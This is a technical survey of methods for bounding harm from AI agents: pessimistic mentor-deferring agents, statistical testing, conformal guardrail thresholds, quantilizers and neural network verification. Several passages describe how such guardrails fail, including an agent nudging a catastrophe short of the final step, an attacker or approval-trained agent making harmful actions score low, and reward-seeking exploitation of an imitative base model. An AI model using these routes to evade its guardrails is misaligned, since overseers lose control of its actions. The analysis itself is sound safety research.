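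The required pessimism is also extreme. If $\tau_E$ takes 20 more bits to write down than the truth, $c_E$ is about one in a million. Even if the true theory has nearly all the weight at the start, keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor choose every action at first. This would raise the weight of the true theory but would not change $c_E$.

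They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent would still outperform people, because people often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. But the safety theorem guarantees nothing about this $E$ at 99%. It isn't clear how much of the advantage would remain at 99.999999%.

### What the theorems assume

Both results assume realizability, meaning that the agent's countable sets of candidates include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The sets of actions, observations and rewards are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The rewards the agent receives must also stay above some fixed positive number, so the agent can consider zero reward possible but never receives it. The agent also needs exact posteriors and enough computation to find the policy with the best worst-case performance.

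The safety theorem also requires the collection to contain every theory that a computer can run within certain limits on time and memory, which guarantees that $\tau_E$ is in it. A computer must be able to tell from the history and the proposed action, within somewhat tighter limits, whether $E$ is happening. The designers don't have to describe $E$, but they do have to set $\beta$ high enough for it, which is hard for an event nobody has thought of.

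The performance results describe only the long run. Cohen and Hutter give no date by which the agent will match the mentor.

### What "unprecedented" leaves out

The safety theorem covers only first occurrences. If the mentor once deleted a file that had no backup, the agent may do the same. The more specific event "deletes the only copy of the thesis" may still be unprecedented, but more specific events usually take more bits to describe and so need a higher $\beta$. The theorem also does not rule out the mentor causing $E$, so its guarantee protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause it.

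An example shows a further gap. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, whatever the value of $\beta$. Let $E$ be the moment when an observer becomes 99% certain that the choices favour heads. $E$ would have only a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but with the agent it is certain to happen eventually.

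This result and the safety theorem can both hold because the mentor can make the choice that finally convinces the observer. Under the safety theorem, the agent is unlikely to trigger $E$ when $\beta$ is close enough to 1, but it can still make an event far more likely without taking the last step. For example, it might nearly fill a laptop's disk, so that the mentor's next routine save causes the first overflow.

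### A simpler agent with a guaranteed rate

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve similar results with a large possible penalty instead of a maximum over theories. Their agent uses the ordinary posterior average, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, a novel action offers little extra gain and might bring a huge loss. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's best expected value is $-1$ or lower. With $L$ at 2,000, a 0.1% chance of receiving $-L$ from then on is enough to trigger this, even if the agent expects the maximum reward otherwise.

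Mentors also take over at random times, but less often as time goes on. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the total number of steps. For a million steps, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, though the bound multiplies this by large constants. A larger $L$ makes the agent more pessimistic and weakens the performance guarantee, because several terms in the bound grow with the square of $L$ and one with the cube.

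The agent also needs its mentors for a long time. In the theorem's schedule, a mentor session starts at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps, where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, mentors would control about 70% of steps around the millionth step and about a quarter around the billionth. That would be impractical for a human mentor, but it might work if the mentor is an older AI system that people already trust.

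The safety result is again that a mentor, not the agent's own policy, will be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple event. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this result doesn't weaken as the environment gets more complex. With several mentors, however, the agent avoids only what all of them avoid, so one careless mentor can set a bad precedent.

### Imitating the mentor

An agent can also copy a person it trusts instead of modelling harm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply the plausible-set rule to models of a demonstrator's policy instead of theories about the world. Their imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

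Suppose one model assigns a 70% probability to the demonstrator archiving a folder and 30% to deleting it, while another assigns 50% to each. The imitator archives the folder with probability 50%, deletes it with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 20%. Pessimism here takes up the demonstrator's time instead of blocking useful actions.

As with theories, the demonstrator's true policy $\pi^d$ stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/P(\pi^d)$. As long as it does, the imitator never takes an action the demonstrator would never take. At any step, the total probability of an action, including the times when the imitator asks, is at most double what it would be if the demonstrator acted alone.

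The limit on queries applies to the cube of the query probability $\theta_t$. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{P(\pi^d)} + 12\right)$$

The query probability must therefore tend to zero, but the total number of queries can still be infinite. For example, $\theta_t = t^{-0.4}$ has a finite sum of cubes and leads to about 6,600 queries in the first million steps.

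In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than this limit. It chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with 531,441 possible demonstrator models and $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant. No client left in any of the 20 runs. With a uniform prior, the theorem's limit for this setting is about $2 \times 10^{50}$. The theorem shows that queries eventually become rare, but the evidence that they can be few in practice comes from a simulation in which the true model was available.

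Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of a bad event over a whole run. If the true model stays in the set, an event that is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts alone is also unlikely with the imitator. This result holds only if the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way regardless of who took it.

The bound tightens very slowly, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of the event's probability. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.001$, the bound for a 1,000-step run drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator gives a probability below about $10^{-345{,}000}$, and no practical safety case could rely on that number. The authors consider the need for the true model and a well-chosen $\alpha$ to be the main weaknesses of their results.

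### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes nobody can help while the agent is working, but there is a record of past behaviour. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, study an algorithm that learns only from such a record. From the estimated value of each action, it subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$ large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability, and then picks the action with the highest result. For a task of $H$ steps, with state $s_h$ and action $a_h$ at step $h$, they prove that its loss relative to the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

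$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\right]$$

The expectation is over the path that the best policy would take, so a shortage of data increases the bound only if it concerns good actions.

Suppose rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1. The record contains 100 trials of action A, whose true average reward is 0.5, and one trial of action B, whose true average is 0. An algorithm that picks the higher observed average chooses B about 31% of the time. Subtracting two standard errors from each average cuts this to about 1%. But if B's true average is 1, the cautious algorithm still chooses A, the worse action, about 90% of the time.

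This loss may be due to the limits of the data rather than to pessimism. Jin and colleagues show that when rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case with the same data. If the data cover the best policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded runs. The data must come from the environment in which the algorithm will act, but they need not cover every action.

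Demonstrations likewise help by providing data about a good way to do the task. However, the theorem is about average reward, and a guardrail has to deal with rare disasters. The theorem is also of little use for the cleanup command, because the record contains no trials of that command and the penalty is therefore as large as it can be.

### When nobody safe is available to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that in general an algorithm must either ask a mentor constantly or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But it also shows that if an ordinary algorithm could learn the mentor's kind of policy in a setting without catastrophes, an algorithm that asks for help can learn it safely while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this result to agents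 that must also maximize reward, assuming that what they learn in one situation carries over to similar ones.

For some tasks no such mentor exists, perhaps because nobody has done the task before. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only act or abstain. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0 and provides no information. If every situation is very different from the ones the agent knows, no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss relative to the best choices will tend to zero. The agent can't safely find out whether acting would be disastrous or beneficial, and if it always abstains, it might give up the benefits forever.

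The agent can do better if it knows something about how situations relate. Liaw and Plaut assume that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. Their algorithm acts only near the familiar situation, where a mistake can do limited damage, and stops acting wherever evidence shows that acting is harmful. When situations are i.i.d., its average loss tends to zero.

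However, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of features needed to describe a situation grows, and describing the state of a laptop takes many. Similar commands can also have very different effects, since one wrong character in a file path can make a command delete the wrong folder. Finally, abstaining has to be safe, which it usually is when the action is running a cleanup command but not when it is steering a car.

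## Statistical bounds that need no model of how harm comes about

Unlike most of the guarantees so far, statistical bounds don't require a collection of theories or policies that includes the true one. They use the number of past cases that ended in harm to put an upper limit on how often similar cases will, and the calculation is the same whether the harm is a deleted thesis or a leaked password. This makes them the best evidence that bounding harm can be easier than predicting it. But they only limit the rate of harm over many cases, which can be low even when the next action is very dangerous.

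### Counting harmless trials

Suppose an agent tidies 299 laptops, a random sample from a large company, and nobody loses any work. If each job had harm probability $p$ and the jobs were independent, $n$ jobs in a row would be harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 299, that is just under 5%. So an agent with a harm rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. In general, $n$ harmless trials support the claim "at most $p$" with confidence $1-\delta$ when

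$$(1-p)^n \le \delta, \quad\text{or}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At 95% confidence and for small $p$, this is about $3/p$. A bound of 1% takes about 300 trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

None of the 299 jobs caused harm, so nobody could use them to train a model that tells harmful jobs from harmless ones. They still support an upper bound on the probability of harm, without a prior or a true theory, provided that the jobs are independent and resemble future ones and that the checker catches every harm. If the checker misses half of all harms, the bound doubles. If it misses one kind of harm completely, no number of trials will reveal that kind.

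The bound applies to the average job. If the agent always destroys data on one unusual type of disk and 0.5% of the company's laptops have that disk, the 1% bound is correct, but the owners of those laptops are certain to lose work.

### Safe agents that fail the test

A rule that allows no harm also rejects many acceptable agents. An agent with a true harm rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of causing at least one loss in 299 jobs. Even at a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 26%. The tester can instead run 473 jobs and allow one loss, but the agent with the 0.5% rate still fails about two times in three.

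A better test can reduce this problem, but only up to a point. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, give a lower bound on the number of independent episodes that any valid test needs on average. Let $q$ be the agent's true harm rate, $q^*$ the limit, $\delta$ the permitted chance of certifying an unsafe agent, and $\beta$ the permitted chance of failing this safe one. The minimum is

$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\,\delta)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,\,q^*)}, \quad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

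Here kl is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no events with probabilities $a$ and $b$. If the agent never causes harm and $\beta$ is zero, this is exactly the formula for harmless trials. With a limit of 1% and both error rates at 5%, the formula gives:

| True harm rate | Minimum average number of episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 264 |
| 0.1% | 393 |
| 0.5% | about 1,700 |
| 0.9% | about 51,000 |

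Measuring a harm rate of 0.9% to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take about 34,000 episodes. So for an agent this close to the limit, proving that it is under the limit is no easier than estimating its harm rate accurately. The bound needs far fewer episodes than the estimate only when the agent's harm rate is far below the limit.

### Reusing old records

A company that already runs an agent may want to use existing logs to judge a new guardrail. If the new guardrail would have allowed everything the agent did in an episode, the log already shows what would happen. But if it would have blocked a command and let the agent try something else, the log doesn't show what the agent would have tried. Zhao and colleagues propose saving the state of the test environment before risky commands, then rerunning only the episodes whose outcomes can't be determined from the log.

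This can save a lot of work. Suppose the log shows harm in 0.2% of all episodes and leaves the outcome of another 10% open, and that 3% of those would end in harm, so the total harm rate is 0.5%. With the same 1% limit and 5% error rates, and taking the log's figures as exact, the minimum drops from about 1,700 new episodes to about 120 reruns. But the saved state may not reproduce the original situation exactly. If this could change the harm rate in the reruns by 2 percentage points, the minimum rises to about 270. If the change could be 5 points, no valid test can certify the safe guardrail more often than it might certify an unsafe one.

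The researchers tried the method on an agent in a test environment, where harm meant breaking one of the environment's rules. Their approval rule allowed a harm rate of up to 25%. Using 7,200 logged episodes alone, they could narrow the harm rate only to between 24% and 35% for one guardrail and between 10% and 45% for another. Reruns gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, and live tests gave 28.8% and 16.5%. The reruns led to the same decisions as the live tests and used half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to decide both cases.

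Old evidence may not apply after other changes. When the researchers replaced the agent's model, the new one did not reproduce any of the 99 logged episodes, so the log provided no evidence about its harm rate. Telling the agent about the guardrail also made it abandon tasks more often than predicted from the log. The statistical method assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the change, and none of the experiments tested agents that were trying to evade oversight.

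### Rates too low to test

Engineers knew about the limits of testing long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

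Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve this. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that the faults that cause errors most often are found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves reliability less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to become confident that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

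They also calculate what a clean record supports. Someone who starts with no relevant beliefs and sees $t_0$ hours without failure should give the system a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

of running for another $t$ hours without failure. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 100,000 is about 1%. To expect an even chance of a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

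Another idea is to combine several imperfect systems. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that vote on each output, where each version fails once in a million executions. If the failures are independent and the program runs once a second, the system has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they are not independent, the chance could be as high as about one in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

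The same problem affects guardrails. Suppose two guardrails each miss 1% of harmful actions. Together they miss 0.01% if their mistakes are independent, but they could miss 1% if both miss the same actions. Confirming with 95% confidence that they miss no more than 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmful test actions, with at least one guardrail catching each.

AI agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of decisions tested, and a developer can run many copies of an agent at once, often faster than real time. If an episode costs ten cents, 3 million episodes cost $300,000, which a large AI company could afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and add that they never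 meant to set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. However, as the number of trials grows, doubts about whether the test environment is realistic and the failure checks are reliable become more important than the statistics.

### Confidence is not a probability of harm

Someone deciding whether to run an agent may need a single figure for the probability that the next job causes harm. "99% confident that the rate is below 0.05%" is not that figure, because it gives no limit for the remaining 1%. Conservative Bayesian inference fills the gap with the worst case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who has confidence $1-x$ that the failure probability is at most $y$ and will not say anything more. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this puts weight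 $1-x$ on a failure probability of exactly $y$ and weight $x$ on certain failure. The average is

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy$$

So to support a failure probability of one in a thousand, with $y$ at one in ten thousand, an expert needs about 99.91% confidence. Without further evidence, the supported probability cannot be smaller than the doubt $x$. To support one in a million, the expert would need less than one-in-a-million doubt about the whole argument, including whether the tests resembled real use.

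Successful trials lower the bound a great deal. If we are 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.05%, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.05% before any trials. After 50 trials without failure, the bound drops to 0.0573%. A single success rules out certain failure. After 50, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 2%, which is low enough that a system could plausibly pass all 50 trials but too low to add much to the average failure probability.

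This method is less extreme than taking the highest harm probability in a plausible set. It uses the worst prior that fits the expert's stated beliefs but still averages over the possible failure rates, so new evidence lowers the figure gradually.

However, the figure never drops below 0.05%, because the worst-case prior puts no weight on lower rates. To get below that, the expert has to state a further belief, such as a probability that the failure rate is below some smaller value. The figure would then approach that value as successful trials accumulate. But Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating the extreme ends of a distribution. They think experts would be more comfortable giving a probability that the system has no faults, for instance if it is simple and formally verified. Such a probability would be much harder to justify for an agent built on a language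 model.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasise in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior also depends on the question. Before any trials, the same expert's upper bound on the chance of failure in one job is 1.05%. Treating this as the fixed risk of each of 100 independent jobs gives a 65% chance of at least one failure, whereas working out the worst case for all 100 jobs together gives only about 6%. The larger figure is also a valid bound, but it counts the same 1% doubt again for every job. A guardrail that adds up pessimistic estimates for each step of a long task could therefore refuse many acceptable tasks.

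All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

### Setting a guardrail's threshold from labelled cases

The methods so far judge a whole agent. *Conformal risk control* sets the threshold of a guardrail that judges each action. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to an agent that operates a phone. A model gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the guardrail allows the action if the score is at most $\tau$. To choose $\tau$, the developer collects $n$ actions with labels showing which are harmful, and takes the largest $\tau$ for which

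$$\frac{(\text{harmful labelled actions with score} \le \tau) + 1}{n+1} \le r$$

where $r$ is the target harm rate. The probability that a new proposed action is harmful and gets through is then at most $r$.

This works if the labelled actions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new action is then equally likely to be any of the $n+1$ actions. If at most a fraction $r$ of them are both harmful and allowed, the probability that the new one is both is at most $r$. The new action's label is still unknown, so the formula adds 1 as if it were harmful and allowed.

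Even if the threshold lets through none of the harmful labelled actions, the left side is $1/(n+1)$. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 labelled cases, and with fewer, the rule can't justify allowing any action. With 999, the threshold can let through up to nine harmful labelled actions. A target of one in a million needs at least 999,999 cases.

This guarantee needs only 99 cases, far fewer than the 299 harmless trials above, because it is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee averages over the labelled cases as well as the new one. A developer who by chance collects unrepresentative cases may therefore get a bad threshold. If 99 cases lead to a threshold that lets through no harmful labelled action, its true harm rate may exceed 2% about 14% of the time and 3% about 5% of the time. The same data thus support a bound of 1% on average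 or about 3% with 95% confidence.

The guarantee holds even if the risk scores are worthless. Suppose 10% of proposed actions are harmful. With random scores, the guardrail meets a 1% harm target by refusing about 90% of all actions, including harmless ones. With perfect scores, it can allow every harmless action. The guardrail can therefore bound harm without predicting it, but it needs good predictions to avoid refusing too many harmless actions.

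The bound is also often close to the actual rate. *ReCIRC* (2026) gives the standard result that, under mild conditions, the expected harm is at least $r - 2/(n+1)$ when harm counts as 0 or 1. With a target $r$ of 1% and $n = 999$ labelled cases, that is at least 0.8%. The method chooses the most permissive threshold it can justify, so the guardrail will allow most of the harm that the target permits. If only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a guardrail with a 1% target and enough labelled cases can allow every action.

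The 1% limit is also measured against all the actions the agent proposes, including those the guardrail refuses, although Feng and colleagues describe it as a limit on the share of autonomous actions that are harmful. If the guardrail allows one proposal in ten, up to 10% of the actions it allows could be harmful and the 1% limit would still be met.

The proof also assumes that a stricter threshold never increases harm. This can fail if the guardrail stops an agent after it deletes the original files but before it saves the new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) that without this assumption the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that stability can replace the assumption. Stability roughly means that leaving a case out of the labelled data does not make the threshold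 much worse for that case.

Exchangeability is harder to guarantee because people install new apps and interfaces change. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) aims to relax the requirement, and Feng and colleagues give more weight to labelled cases from apps that are common in actual use. This weighting can correct for a measurable change in which apps people use, but it doesn't help against an attacker who rewrites a malicious message until the guardrail gives the resulting action a low score. An agent trained to get its actions approved could also learn to make harmful actions score low. In both cases, the new actions no longer resemble the labelled ones, so the harm rate can be far above the target.

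### Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

An agent that searches for the best action may find one that rarely or never occurred in past data. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes limiting the search. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the ways a careful technician might tidy a laptop. It ranks them by how well they do the task and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities. This makes no action more than $1/q$ times as probable as before. If $\gamma(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ the quantilizer's probability and $c(a)$ the expected harm, then

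$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

If the technician loses work in 0.01% of jobs and $q$ is 1%, the quantilizer loses work in at most 1% of them. Nobody has to specify what counts as harm, because the inequality holds for every non-negative measure of it. Taylor also proves that no other rule with the same protection against every such measure has better expected performance.

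Someone still has to show that the technician is safe. About 3,000 jobs without harm would show, with 95% confidence, that the technician's harm rate is at most 0.1%. With $q$ at 10%, this gives an upper bound of 1% on the quantilizer's harm rate. Halving $q$ makes the agent more selective but doubles the number of harmless jobs needed to keep the same bound.

The worst case occurs when all the harmful actions are in the top fraction. That is plausible if the agent's goal is to free up disk space, since deleting everything frees the most. The agent also has to choose a whole plan at once. If it picks from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps, the factor could reach 10 billion, which makes the bound vacuous.

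In practice, the trusted distribution would probably come from a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) warn in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this can fail to provide the intended protection. They study a related method, common in training language models, that rewards a model for doing well and penalises it for moving away from an imitative base model. In an unfamiliar situation, a Bayesian imitator can't rule out simple behaviours that the person it imitates would never choose, so it gives them some probability. An agent seeking reward can then switch to one of these behaviours for a small penalty.

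The same problem affects quantilizers. Suppose the technician would never wipe the disk, but the imitator would with probability 0.1%. If wiping the disk gets the highest score and $q$ is 0.1%, the quantilizer wipes it every time. Taylor's inequality still holds, but its bound is a multiple of the imitator's harm rate instead of the technician's, which is zero.

In an experiment in Cohen and Hutter's paper, further training of a language model gave some evidence that the problem is relevant in practice, though current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. As a remedy, the paper proposes replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* takes this approach, which again requires the plausible set to include a correct model of the person.

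## When a bound is cheaper to compute than the probability

A correct model of the laptop, its files and its owner determines the harm probability of every command without more data. But computing that probability may take longer than the agent can wait. Computing an upper bound can be much faster, depending on how low the bound has to be and on what the agent has already observed.

### Simulating forward

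If the model can generate random outcomes, a computer can simulate the proposed command many times and count the losses. By the formula for harmless trials, 300 runs without a loss support an upper bound of 1% on the probability of a loss, with 95% confidence. A more complicated model makes each run slower, but doesn't increase the number of runs needed.

An accurate estimate takes far more runs when harm is rare. If the true harm probability is 0.001%, measuring it to within a tenth of its value takes about 38 million runs at the same confidence, while showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. The number of runs needed for the bound depends on the threshold rather than on how rare the harm is, as long as the true probability is far below the threshold.

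However, the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the threshold. At a thousand runs per second, a bound of 1% takes a third of a second, a bound of one in a billion takes about five weeks, and a bound of one in a trillion takes about 95 years. So simulation can quickly bound the probability of everyday harms, but not of catastrophes that need a very low threshold.

### Harm that depends on a formula

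To bound very small probabilities, a computer has to analyse the model instead of just running it. A common type of model is a *Bayesian network*, in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few other variables. For example, whether a backup succeeds may depend on whether the disk is full. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing probabilities in these networks is *NP-hard*, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The time needed grows exponentially with the size of the network in the worst case, according to *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks*.

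It is hard even to tell whether the harm probability is above zero. Suppose a fair coin decides each of $n$ yes-or-no variables, and harm occurs exactly when some logical formula about them is true. If the formula is "A and not B and (B or C)", one of the eight combinations causes harm, so the probability is 1/8. Adding "and not C" makes harm impossible. With 60 variables there are about $10^{18}$ combinations, and deciding whether any of them makes the formula true is the *satisfiability problem*, the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

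Now suppose a fast program computes an upper bound $U$ on the harm probability. The bound is always sound, and it is always below $2^{-n}$ when harm is impossible. If at least one combination makes the formula true, the harm probability is at least $2^{-n}$, so $U$ is too. Therefore

$$U \ge 2^{-n} \quad\text{exactly when some combination makes the formula true}$$

The program would solve the satisfiability problem. So unless that problem has a fast solution, any sound bound that can be computed quickly must sometimes be $2^{-n}$ or higher for a harm that cannot happen. Soundness alone is easy to guarantee, since the program could always output 1, but it is hard to guarantee that the bound is also tight.

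This doesn't matter much with a threshold of 1%, because with 30 variables $2^{-n}$ is about one in a billion. But a guardrail needs the probability of harm given what the agent has observed, and this can be hard to bound at any threshold. Add an alarm to the example, which sounds if the formula is true or if $2n$ further coins all land heads. Suppose the agent hears the alarm. If no combination makes the formula true, the probability of harm is zero. Otherwise,

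$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{alarm}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1+2^{-n}}$$

With ten variables or more, this is above 99.9%. A fast, sound bound that was below 99.9% whenever harm was impossible would again solve the satisfiability problem. Simulation may not help, because the alarm might almost never go off in a simulated run. Simulating an agent with a long log presents a similar problem, since hardly any runs will reproduce a particular thousand-line log.

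Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even estimating a conditional probability to within an absolute error of less than 0.5 is, in general, NP-hard (Poole and Mackworth, *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*).

These results describe the worst case, and many networks are easier. If each event in a chain depends only on the one before it, a computer can find the exact harm probability in a single pass. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) state the hardness result for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, and show that approximation is efficient when all the probabilities stay above a fixed minimum. A model of a laptop probably wouldn't meet this condition, because software follows many strict rules that make some outcomes impossible.

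### Checking a neural network

Researchers who verify neural networks have a lot of practical experience with sound bounds. Many networks are built from *ReLU* units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking exactly whether such a network can produce a forbidden output from a given range of inputs is NP-complete. The problem is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly confirm an example of a forbidden output once someone has found it.

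*Interval bound propagation* is a fast alternative. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have, one layer at a time, and ignores how the units depend on each other. For example, take a network with an input $x$ between −1 and 1 and two hidden units:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = a + b$$

Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the interval bound on $y$ is 2. The true maximum is 1, because $a$ and $b$ are never both positive. If $y$ is a danger score and the limit is 1.5, a guardrail using the interval bound refuses a safe input range.

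The computer can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into two cases. When $x$ is between 0 and 1, $b$ is zero, and when $x$ is between −1 and 0, $a$ is zero. In both cases $y$ is at most 1. Two cases are enough here, but a network with $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive units.

Another way is to bound each unit by a straight line instead of a constant. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $a$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $b$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding the two bounds cancels the $x$ terms and gives the exact maximum of 1 without splitting.

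Interval bounds can get much looser in deeper networks. If each further layer takes $2y-1$ as its input and again adds two units of this kind, the true maximum stays at 1, but the interval bound doubles with every layer and reaches 1,024 after ten. Developers can partly avoid this by training a network to have tight interval bounds, as Sven Gowal and colleagues did in 2018, though this usually makes the network less accurate.

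*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well current tools do. A tool earns 10 points for proving that a property holds or finding a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores nothing if it runs out of time or returns "unknown". The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. In the main track it proved 1,982 properties and found 1,182 counterexamples, and the organisers counted one of its results as incorrect.

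Some problems in the competition are also much harder than others. In one set of 60, the task is to determine whether small changes to an image can change how a network classifies it. The set deliberately includes 18 problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds each.

Searching for bad inputs without proving that none exist is less reliable. In the previous year's competition, a tool called SobolBox sampled inputs, adjusted them to find the most extreme outputs, and judged the network safe if none broke the rule. Its developer called these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 55 incorrect results from SobolBox, the most of any tool. When they allowed for tiny rounding errors in the counterexamples, the count rose to 437.

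The largest network in the 2025 competition had 138 million parameters, though some of its problems involved changes to only a single pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The two transformers in that year's dedicated benchmark had two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each, whereas large language models have billions of parameters.

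These proofs are about a network's outputs, so they can't show that a guardrail predicts harm correctly. Someone could prove that a guardrail's harm score stays below 1% for every small change to a command's description, and the command could still delete the only copy of a thesis.

### Estimating rare outputs without a proof

The Alignment Research Center is trying to estimate the probability of rare outputs accurately without proving a bound. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, defines the problem as estimating how likely a model is to produce a particular output when its inputs are drawn from a given random source. If a behaviour is much rarer than one in $n$, a sample of $n$ inputs will almost always contain no cases of it. The sample then can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. Either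 probability is low enough for a guardrail that only needs a bound of one in a thousand, but a developer who wants to train a rare behaviour out of a model has to know whether its probability is falling.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. Like interval propagation, the method describes all the inputs at once and updates the description layer by layer. However, it tracks averages, variances and more complex relationships between units instead of guaranteed ranges, and it leaves out the relationships that should matter least.

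A network's average output can be easy to compute even when the output has no finite bound. In the two-unit network, if $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each hidden unit averages about 0.4, so $y$ averages about 0.8. The interval bound on $y$ is infinite because $x$ can be arbitrarily large.

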